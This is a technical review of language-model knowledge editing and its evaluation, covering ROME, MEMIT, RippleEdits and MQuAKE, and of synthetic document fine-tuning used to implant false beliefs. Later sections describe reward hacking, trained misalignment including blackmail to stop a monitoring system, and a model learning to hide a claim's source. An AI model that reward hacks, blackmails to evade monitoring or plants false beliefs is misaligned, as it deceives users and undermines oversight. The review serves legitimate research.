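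To measure the effect of this ambiguity, Liu and colleagues told models in a prompt that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain, and certainty seemed to fall more in models that reason better. Replacing a bare fact with a description of an event behind it made Llama 2 7B more certain about related questions. In the Twain example, a sentence about his parents' visit to London would settle most of the open questions. These tests changed no weights, so the uncertainty came from the request rather than from a faulty editing method.

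Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give an example of a fact whose consequences aren't obvious. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs, which editing studies don't usually check.

They avoided this problem by training a small model on text about an artificial world with known rules, such as that people born in a place probably have its citizenship. A statistical model fitted to the same text gave the ideal probability for each consequence. For example, if nine in ten people born in London were British, a person whose birthplace was edited to London should be British with a probability of roughly 90%. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the ideal ones. Editing therefore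 failed even where the right answer was known, though the test used only a small model trained on simple sentences.

### Two tests of consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, which tests consequences within two links of an edited fact in the Wikidata knowledge graph. Its main sets contain 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit.

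Four kinds of question test what should change after a fact is injected: logical rules (if A is B's sibling, B is A's), two-step questions about the new object, two-step questions that start from another subject, and aliases. The other two kinds test whether the model keeps other correct answers to the same question, such as a person's existing siblings, and unrelated facts about the same subject.

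The table gives GPT-2 XL's percentage of correct answers on four of these. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training gradients into edits.

| Kind of question | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Two steps, through the new object | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Two steps, from another subject | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Unrelated facts about the same subject | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

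The scores cover only edits that succeeded and questions whose underlying facts the model could already recall. The last row therefore means that all three methods lost more than 60% of the tested facts about the subject that the edit should have left unchanged. The methods handled aliases well, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical rules the most challenging category, which fits the results for ROME and MEMIT but not MEND. Questions about logical rules were much harder when the subject was popular. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on them for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

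Cohen and colleagues also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On average, this beat ROME by 29 points with LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 with GPT-NeoX. These models could infer many of the fact's consequences when the prompt contained it, so ROME's failures weren't simply due to poor reasoning.

Counting only successful edits makes methods hard to compare, because each may succeed on different facts. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied RippleEdits to 100 edits, between 18 and 99 succeeded, depending on the model and method. A method that succeeded only on the easiest edits could look better than one that succeeded on nearly all of them.

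In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked questions that require combining two to four facts. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Before editing, GPT-J could recall each fact in the original chains but answered only 40.5% of the multi-step questions, even though it needed to answer just one of three phrasings correctly. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3% of the new facts and answered 7.4% of the multi-step questions. After MEMIT edits, the figures were 96.2% and 7.0%.

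Examples that showed the model how to write out its reasoning raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%. When the edits were real changes of office-holders instead of invented facts, ROME installed every new fact but scored 0.3% without written reasoning and 11.3% with it.

Keeping the new facts outside the model worked better. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, has the model split a question into parts, answer each part, and check the answer against a searchable list of edits. GPT-J answered 38.9% of the questions this way when the list held only the edits for one question, but 14.2% when it held the edits for 3,000. (In September 2024 they corrected conflicting edits in the test set, so older and newer scores may not be comparable.)

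### Why the consequences don't follow

An edit request contains only the new fact, and many different sets of weights would satisfy it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that these could give completely different answers to every other question. Which one results depends on the editing method, sometimes on minor details of it. (GLAME tries to steer this choice with a knowledge graph.)

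Because MEMIT's key depends only on the subject, an edit can easily teach the model to answer "London" whenever Mark Twain comes up, instead of teaching it that Mark Twain was born in London. In three models edited with MEMIT, the new answer was more probable than the correct one for 70% to 75% of questions about other facts on the same subject, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. For questions about the same relation with other subjects, this happened in 18% to 21% of cases, not far above the original 10% to 16%.

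One cause of the problem was the high learning rate that later methods copied from ROME and MEMIT. They use it in the search for the wanted output, and it gives the resulting vector an abnormal length. Ye and colleagues lowered the rate from 0.5 to 0.01, which brought the length back to normal and reduced the problem more than MEMIT-LTI, a method designed to solve it. An injected vector's length can therefore be a useful warning sign, though the lower rate may also have improved the vector in other ways.

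Two-step questions add further difficulties. ROME edits the model's response to the subject's name, here "Mark Twain", but "Where was the author of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* born?" doesn't contain that name, and the model may identify Twain only after the edited layer. "In which country is Mark Twain's birthplace?" contains the name, but ROME optimizes its output vector to make the model write "London", and later layers may not be able to use that vector to look up London's country. On RippleEdits, ROME did about equally badly on both kinds of question.

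*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separately tests 240 questions that need the edited fact in the first step and 359 that need it in the second. It also tests each step alone, because a wrong final answer could come from damage to the unedited fact.

### Editing more of the path

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, traced multi-step recall to two groups of feed-forward neurons. "Value neurons" directly make the final answer more probable. "Query neurons" act earlier and activate the value neurons, often in response to an intermediate entity that the question doesn't name. In GPT-J, switching off the 100 strongest query neurons in layer 16 lowered accuracy by 46.2%, and doing the same in layer 18 lowered it by 61.9%. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17.

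ACE ranks the layers by how much these neurons contribute, then edits the highest-ranked layers of both kinds. It uses PMET to calculate the changes, with multi-step questions as prompts. The table gives its accuracy on a subset of MQuAKE that the unedited models answered almost perfectly when the prompt included worked examples.

| Method | GPT-J, one edited fact | GPT-J, all questions | Qwen3-8B, one edited fact | Qwen3-8B, all questions |
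|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.5% | 35.0% | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 64.3% | 38.6% | 29.8% | 18.7% |
| PMET | 49.3% | 37.0% | 28.6% | 20.8% |
| ACE | 45.3% | 46.5% | 60.2% | 58.2% |

Yang and colleagues report that ACE beats PMET by 9.44 points on GPT-J and 37.46 on Qwen3-8B. Its gains over the best earlier method for each model are smaller, about 8 and 29 points. On GPT-J, ACE helps only when a question depends on several edited facts. When the question depends on only one, ACE does worse than both PMET and MEMIT.

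Both groups of layers seem to matter. In Qwen3-8B, leaving the two most important value layers unedited reduced accuracy by 40%, and leaving the three most important query layers unedited reduced it by 22%. However, these versions also edited fewer layers. Editing the same number of randomly chosen layers would show how much the choice of layers contributes. The description of the layers also wrongly places GPT-J's value neurons in layers 28 to 30, since the model has only 28 layers.

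### Writing out the steps

Newer chat models can use edited facts without a special editing method. Ye and colleagues edited four chat models and asked them multi-step questions as an ordinary user would, without examples or instructions. Another language model scored the answers for agreement with the new fact, and human ratings largely matched its scores. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

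| Method | Score on multi-step questions (out of 100) | Other questions about the subject for which the new answer was too probable |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.4 | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.6 | 91.7% |
| MEND | 43.0 | 51.3% |
| ROME | 65.8 | 67.3% |
| MEMIT | 60.8 | 75.3% |

The scores behind ROME's average were split, with 56.7% of answers getting full marks and 24.2% getting zero. Ye and colleagues think the model either uses the new fact through the whole chain or doesn't use it at all. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the edited model stated the first step before the second, compared with 75% for the original model.

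With written reasoning, the edit only has to make the model state the new fact. Once the model has written "Mark Twain was born in London", it can answer the next question, about London, from what was already in its weights. The earlier MQuAKE results fit this explanation, since written reasoning helped there too. It probably helps less with reverse questions, because a request for humorists born in London doesn't mention Twain.

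The same edits still spread to other facts about the subject, as the last column shows. Those probabilities come from text completion, so the mistake may be less common in chat. Stronger models also did better on the multi-step questions, but four models from several families are too few to establish a trend.

### How scoring inflated success

Many studies have scored edits by teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator attaches the correct answer to the question and runs the model once, checking its prediction for each token. The model therefore predicts each token from the question and the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. A model that predicts "Albert" first gets that token wrong, but it then receives "Wilhelm" and "Wilhelm Conrad" and may predict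 the other two correctly. If it does, it scores 67%, even though in free generation it would have had to continue from "Albert" and would not have produced the correct answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct wrong answers given by Llama 2 7B. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly under realistic conditions, while the usual scoring gave about 96%. They then examined the causes of this gap using 3,000 questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

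| Scoring conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt as in the edit, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| With free generation | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| With a language model judging the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| With the model deciding when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

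Teacher forcing accounts for 8 to 14 points here. The largest drop comes from no longer cutting the output to the length of the correct answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One wrote the intended "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Some of these failures therefore show that the model can't end an answer properly, rather than that it lacks the new fact.

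Yang and colleagues left out portability, so the 38.5% doesn't directly measure whether consequences follow. According to Ye and colleagues, popular software for testing edits also uses teacher forcing for portability, usually by having the model complete an unfinished sentence. Supplying the correct earlier tokens can raise the score, but the format can also lower it by preventing the model from writing out steps that would help. An old portability score could therefore be too high or too low for a chat model.

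### Models that reason before answering

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take images and write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The edits change what a picture is supposed to show. One edit was meant to make the model identify a photograph of a university library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford. The model scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing, which skips the reasoning, but in free generation it recognised the library, rejected the edit in its reasoning and gave the original answer.

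Huang and colleagues describe three types of failure:

- **Structural collapse:** the model stops producing its usual reasoning format. After fine-tuning or LoRA training, none of the outputs of Vision-R1, a reasoning model, had a valid format.
- **Cognitive dissonance:** the reasoning mentions the new fact but sides with the image. With the new fact in the prompt, Vision-R1 succeeded in 57.2% of ordinary cases, but in only 10.8% where the picture clearly contradicted the edit.
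- **Shallow internalisation:** the edit works only for the original question. GRACE, which stores edits in an external lookup table, succeeded on 91.2% of original questions with Qwen2.5-VL but on 0.2% of reworded ones.

An answer counts as a success only if it is correct and the reasoning explicitly relies on the new fact. By this measure, LoRA succeeded in 73.4% of ordinary cases with a new photograph despite its 0% format score, so structural collapse doesn't always destroy the reasoning. The conflict with images may not carry over to text-only models, since a text question about Mark Twain doesn't come with visible evidence that he was born in Missouri.

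CRANE, Huang and colleagues' method, trains the model in advance to follow retrieved facts even when an image contradicts them. It then retrieves each new fact when needed, without changing the weights. On multi-step questions where the image and the new fact conflict, the model used the fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time but gave the correct final answer only 40.8% of the time.

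## Whether the model treats injected content as true

A model can give the injected answer on cue and still reject it when it has room to reason, as happened with the photograph of the Mexican library. Slocum and colleagues proposed a broader measure, belief depth, for how far an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, divide it into three parts:

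- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the claim when someone argues against it or tells the model to check its own beliefs.
- **Internal representation:** the model's activations for the claim resemble those for statements it knows to be true.

"Belief" is shorthand here for a pattern of behaviour and activations. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs one could look up. A model can therefore appear to believe a claim on one test but not on another.

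### Implanting 24 false claims

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What pretraining contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government quickly crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing about the event |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 | Reports of the real result |
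| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Science that makes the claim doubtful |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Countless texts that contradict it |

Each claim was accompanied by several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including evidence and consequences. This description answers many questions that a bare fact triple leaves open. For example, it can specify whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

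They then implanted the claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways. For prompting, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and rewrote each as a subject whose old object should give way to a new one. The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which takes five steps:

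1. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles.
2. It thinks of specific documents of each kind and writes them.
3. It criticises and revises each one.
4. Software puts the same short marker at the start of every document. Training doesn't ask the model to predict the marker.
5. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train a LoRA adapter of rank 64 to predict the text.

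The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so each claim took about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, which cost roughly $80 to generate. The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The model can learn the claim while also learning that it is a likely topic only after the marker.

### Using the claim and defending it

One egregious claim is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test how generally the model applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers too ambiguous to classify.

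Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, except on some egregious claims, and AlphaEdit did poorly. In one example, the implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on Fibonacci ratios. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the SDF model recommended them and cited invented researchers from the training documents. The prompted model gave nearly the same answer. The AlphaEdit model weighed both sides and never mentioned the claim.

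The claims about events after the cutoff are a weak test because the unedited model often already preferred the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so a false version in which little happened sounded more likely.

When challenged, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe". They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. SDF models sometimes tried to persuade Claude, though they held on to egregious claims less reliably. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

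SDF models don't seem to be just pretending that the implanted claims are true. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions, but its score dropped sharply when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. Training on documents that carried a notice saying they were synthetic and false still implanted all but the egregious claims. Training on conversations whose system prompt told the model to pretend did prevent belief, since the model no longer acted on the claim once the researchers removed that prompt.

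Reasoning for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, also had almost no effect on whether Qwen3-32B treated six injected claims as true, and the model rarely changed its position partway through. But 1,200 tokens is a short chain of reasoning for a current model and, as Slocum and colleagues point out, training may not have taught this one to question its assumptions.

Other users of SDF have found generality harder to achieve. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe experiments at Apollo Research, mainly with OpenAI's open-weight models. The models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it while working on a task. To make the fact come up more, the researchers dropped the marker, left out the web pages in some runs, and wrote documents closer to the test tasks. These changes remove the safeguards that keep a claim out of unrelated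 conversations, so an operator may have to choose between a fact that comes up too often and one that doesn't come up when needed.

### What a truth probe measures

Behaviour alone can't rule out that the model represents a claim as false and says it anyway. Slocum and colleagues therefore looked at the activations with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the running vector $h$ at the end of a statement and calculates

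$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training fits only the direction $w$ and the number $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. The training data here were 200 statements, labelled true or false, about the categories of real things, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company, and $h$ came from layer 35.

The researchers then applied the probe to the implanted claims and to the facts they replaced. They counted an implanted claim as successful if the probe classified it as true and the original fact as false. By this standard, prompting and SDF succeeded for most claims, except the egregious ones.

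Prompting passed this test even though the model often abandoned prompted claims in an argument, which is a reason for caution. A probe also measures only one direction in $h$ and ignores everything else. Suppose a known truth has the vector (2, 0), an implanted claim (2, 3) and a known falsehood (−2, 0). With $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the probe ignores the second coordinate, so it gives the truth and the implanted claim the same probability, 88%, and the falsehood 12%. With $w = (1, -1)$ and the same $b$, the truth still gets 88%, but the implanted claim gets only 27%.

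Slocum and colleagues looked for such a difference with what they call adversarial probes. They used documents to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these topics and tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true claims were a control, because without them a probe could catch the false claims just by recognising traces of synthetic text.

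These probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed all the SDF claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers left the implanted true claims out of the probes' training, the probes identified more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, so SDF leaves traces unrelated to truth.

Even the probe with the control may respond to something other than falsehood. When the researchers broke its direction into more interpretable parts, some related to false statements, but others to hypothetical situations or to whether something was normal. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have been responding to those words. So a model can represent an implanted claim differently from a known truth without disbelieving it.

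If no linear probe at one layer separates a claim from known truths, the model may still represent them differently in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the measured direction when it answers. Testing that would require changing the activation along that direction and seeing whether the answer changes.

Implanted claims can also differ from pretrained knowledge by affecting a model's activations on unrelated text, as when a claim about the baking temperature of cakes affects activations on text about football. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject, including by SDF, leaves signs of that subject in the activations. Mixing in pretraining data mostly removed these signs, though they couldn't rule out other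 problems. The adversarial probe experiment omitted such data to save computation, so implanted claims may have been easier to detect in its models than in those used for the main tests.

### Whether the comparison with AlphaEdit is fair

AlphaEdit, which writes to feed-forward weights, failed on every part of belief depth. But the experiment compared two whole procedures that differed in much more than where they changed the model, so it doesn't show that feed-forward weights can hold only shallow facts.

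Some of AlphaEdit's disadvantage probably comes from its input. It received a list of short rewrites, while SDF used 40,000 documents per claim. Using the same training method throughout, Slocum and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description and others on the same number of increasingly varied documents. Scores on direct questions barely changed, but scores on the generality tests rose substantially with variety.

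Giving AlphaEdit more rewrites of each claim brought no consistent improvement, so more text of the same kind is not enough. Still, each rewrite only links a subject to an object, whereas a document can use the claim in a recipe or an accident report.

The claims were also poorly suited to AlphaEdit. A rewrite such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, but adding the year, state and topic puts more unrelated information into the activation key.

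The location of the changes also differed, though the paper leaves some of this unclear. Slocum and colleagues say AlphaEdit changes the up-projection in one layer, but the published method changes $W_{\text{down}}$, so this may be an error in their description. For SDF, they give the adapters' rank but don't say which matrices they adapted, so the adapters may or may not have included attention. Højmark and Scheurer, who mostly followed the same recipe, adapted the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the final matrix that scores tokens, but Slocum and colleagues may have chosen differently.

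The adapters' rank is unlikely to explain SDF's success. Rank-1 adapters, which change each matrix in only one direction, did much worse than rank-64 adapters after one pass through the documents, but implanted strong beliefs after ten. An AlphaEdit update for many sentences can use more directions, but only in one matrix, while adapters usually change matrices throughout the model.

A fair test would be to train three copies of the model on the same documents, with adapters only in the feed-forward layers, only in attention, or in both, and then repeat the belief tests on each. Cortex worked better when it trained only the feed-forward layers, so the feed-forward version might well succeed. However, Cortex's tests didn't include an opponent arguing that the information was false.

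### A belief that did not carry into later training

If an implanted claim worked like pretrained knowledge, it should also affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with reward hacking, getting a high score on a task without doing it, for example by making a program exit before its tests run.

Models that learn to reward hack during reinforcement learning can become misaligned more broadly, and may deceive users or cooperate with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting can prevent the broader misalignment by telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on the tests, but mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could have the same effect in advance.

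They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. That is ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The belief tests suggested that the training had worked. The model approved of reward hacking more than the original did, including after a debate, and judged examples of its own cheating more favourably.

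The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases. They scored misalignment as the average of ten measures, most of them from simulated conversations. In one measure, the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system.

Models given the documents ended up more misaligned. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. Inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

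Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning, because training on the documents alone raised the blackmail measure from about 0 to 0.9. With that measure excluded, learning to cheat raised the average from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on the documents, and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original model. The documents therefore seem to have made the effect of learning to cheat worse.

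A second experiment shows that SDF can influence later learning. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents containing the claim that models which cheat on tests also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used this reasoning much more often when answering ethical questions. Training on the documents alone or on cheating alone had little effect. They conclude that SDF can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

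Another possible explanation is that the model fully accepted the documents but still treated its own behaviour as wrong. The sample document that Jose and Stastny publish praises systems that find a loophole *and report it*, while the coding tasks rewarded the model for using loopholes without reporting them. The model's more favourable view of its own cheating counts against this explanation, but Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific tricks might have worked better. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement, a kind of belief that Slocum and colleagues had not studied. Whatever the explanation, passing the belief tests did not predict how the model would respond to further training.

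### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a labelled field of its system prompt as true. Each training example put a false claim in this field, followed by a document written as if the claim were true, and they trained the model to predict only the document. They call the method prompt-conditioned SDF.

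This method trains the model to have a general tendency to treat the field's contents as knowledge. A new claim is held only in the prompt rather than in the weights, so it disappears with the prompt, much like a temporary entry.

The main measure was the belief rate, the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the field or the prompt, either in the answer or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about claims that were not in the training data, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 to 0.65 after training on 100 claims. Each further tenfold increase in the number of claims added about 0.1, and the rate reached 0.86 with 10,000.

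Some of this gain reflects a change in how the model attributes the claim. In a related test, the original model went along with 30% of false claims but usually named the prompt as its source. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of claims, but it cited the prompt in most cases and acted without citing it at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger describe most of its apparent belief as following the field.

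The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. After training on 4,000 claims, Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of about 0.6 on 50 claims from two public datasets, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own test claims.

Ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single claim, were only slightly better at using the claim to work out consequences or make estimates, but they maintained it better when challenged. In a pushback test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said authoritative references stated the opposite. The prompt-conditioned model still asserted the claim after both challenges in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

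Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally registered the claim as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the running vector $h_\ell$ at a middle layer $\ell$ would affect the model's final vector, and turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s_\ell = U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

$J_\ell$ is the estimated effect, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and $U$ is the matrix that scores tokens. The falsity readout is the number of words such as "false" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese, among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table gives this number averaged over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model has read the claim.

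| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF, trained on this claim | False | 0.006 |
| SDF, trained on another claim | False | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The prompt-conditioned model's readout was almost the same for false claims as for true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change this, so failure of the original lens doesn't fully explain the result.

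A low readout doesn't necessarily mean the model believes a claim. Training also lowered the readout for ordinary false statements placed in the system prompt outside the field, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model had become less likely to flag falsehoods anywhere in the system prompt. The readout also didn't predict which claims the prompt-conditioned model would defend when challenged (rank correlation of 0.03).

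In a further stage, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward answers that acted on the claim without naming its source. This raised the share of claims held under pushback to 55%. However, the reward was nearly identical to the belief rate, so the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the claim any more. Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust. In one failed run, for example, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 after its written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, which left little text where it could mention the prompt.

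## How edits damage unrelated abilities

An edit can successfully add a new fact to a model and still make the model worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms. A flaw in ROME's original code can ruin a model in a single edit, but a small correction removes the flaw. Over many successive edits, the weights and the target outputs can make each other larger until the model breaks down. Edits may also cause large relative changes in directions that the model hardly uses, though the evidence that this harms its answers is mixed.

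### One edit that breaks a model

Benz and colleagues tried three ROME edits on GPT-2 XL.

| Edited prompt | New answer | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of | Australia | Several tokens, opens the prompt | No damage |
| The capital of Germany is | Paris | One token, inside the prompt | No damage |
| China is located on the continent of | Antarctica | One token, opens the prompt | Perplexity up about 50-fold |

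In a harmless edit, the size of the weight change and the denominator of the ROME formula, $k^\top C^{-1}k$, are both around 10. In the China edit, the denominator was about 1,000 times smaller, and dividing by it made the weight change about 1,000 times larger.

Two papers from 2024, *The Fall of ROME* and *Rebuilding ROME*, trace the problem to the code, which mixes two versions of the key. One is ROME's usual average key $\bar k$, in which other text precedes the subject. The other is the key $k_b$ from the bare prompt:

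$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k_b}$$

The keys $k_b$ and $\bar k$ are usually similar. But the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its activations differ sharply from those of the same token later in the text. When a one-token subject opens the prompt, $k_b$ comes from the first position and $\bar k$ doesn't, so their product can be close to zero.

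Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar k = (1, 1)$ and $k_b = (1, -0.98)$. The denominator is then 0.02, but it would be 2 if the code used $\bar k$ twice. To change the first output number by 2, the code therefore adds 100 to each weight in the first row instead of adding 1. The edited prompt gets the right output, since 100 − 98 = 2, but the first output number for the key (1, 0) also changes by 100.

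The corrected version, R-ROME, uses the same key throughout. When Benz and colleagues used it for the China edit, all their measurements returned to normal. This kind of collapse therefore comes from a bug in one method, ROME, and older results for that method may overstate the danger of a single edit.

### Weights and target outputs that enlarge each other

Long series of edits cause a different problem. Liu and colleagues, in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, derive it from the ROME formula. With $C$ as the identity, edit number $n$ changes the matrix to

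$$W_n = W_{n-1} + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}, \qquad v_{\text{old}} = W_{n-1}k$$

Let $\|W\|^2$ be the sum of the squared entries of $W$. Expanding the square gives

$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}\|^2 + 2\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\|k\|^2}$$

and the numerator simplifies to a difference of two squared lengths:

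$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever an edit makes the layer's output for the edited key longer than it was before. In the earlier worked edit, the matrix had diagonal entries 1 and 2, so $\|W\|^2$ was 5. The edit changed the output for the key (1, 1) from (1, 2), with squared length 5, to (3, 2), with squared length 13. The formula gives 5 + (13 − 5)/2 = 9. The edited matrix has entries 2, 1, 0 and 2, whose squares also sum to 9.

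The growth becomes exponential if a larger matrix also leads to longer target outputs. Liu and colleagues measured this during editing and found roughly straight-line relationships:

$$\mathbb{E}\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 \approx s_{\text{new}}\|W\|^2 + b_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2 \approx s_{\text{old}}\|W\|^2 + b_{\text{old}}$$

The slope $s_{\text{new}}$ was larger than $s_{\text{old}}$. The length of the keys hardly changed, so $1/\|k\|^2$ is close to a constant $K$. Substituting all this into the recursion gives

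$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|^2 \approx \rho\,\mathbb{E}\|W_{n-1}\|^2 + K(b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}), \qquad \rho = 1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}) > 1$$

and after $n$ edits

$$\mathbb{E}\|W_n\|^2 \approx \rho^n\,\|W_0\|^2 + \alpha(\rho^n - 1), \qquad \alpha = \frac{b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}$$

With a $\rho$ of 1.001, the factor $\rho^n$ is only 1.1 after 100 edits but almost 150 after 5,000, so an editor that looks safe in a short test can fail in a long one.

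The slopes come from measurements, so the derivation doesn't prove that every series of edits must make the matrix grow this way. But the prediction fit MEMIT on Llama 3 and GPT-J, where the logarithm of the matrix's size rose almost linearly. Limiting the size of each change doesn't necessarily stop the growth, because a small step added to a long $v_{\text{old}}$ can still produce a longer $v_{\text{new}}$.

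### Keeping the target output at a fixed length

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is one extra line of code. Before writing each fact, it rescales the target output to a fixed length $\tau$ and keeps its direction:

$$v_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \tau\,\frac{v_{\text{new}}}{\|v_{\text{new}}\|}$$

$\tau$ comes from trial edits of 1,000 random facts on the original model. Since the new output's length no longer depends on the matrix, $s_{\text{new}}$ becomes zero and the growth factor becomes $1 - Ks_{\text{old}}$. The measured factor was between 0 and 1, so the matrix should approach a limit.

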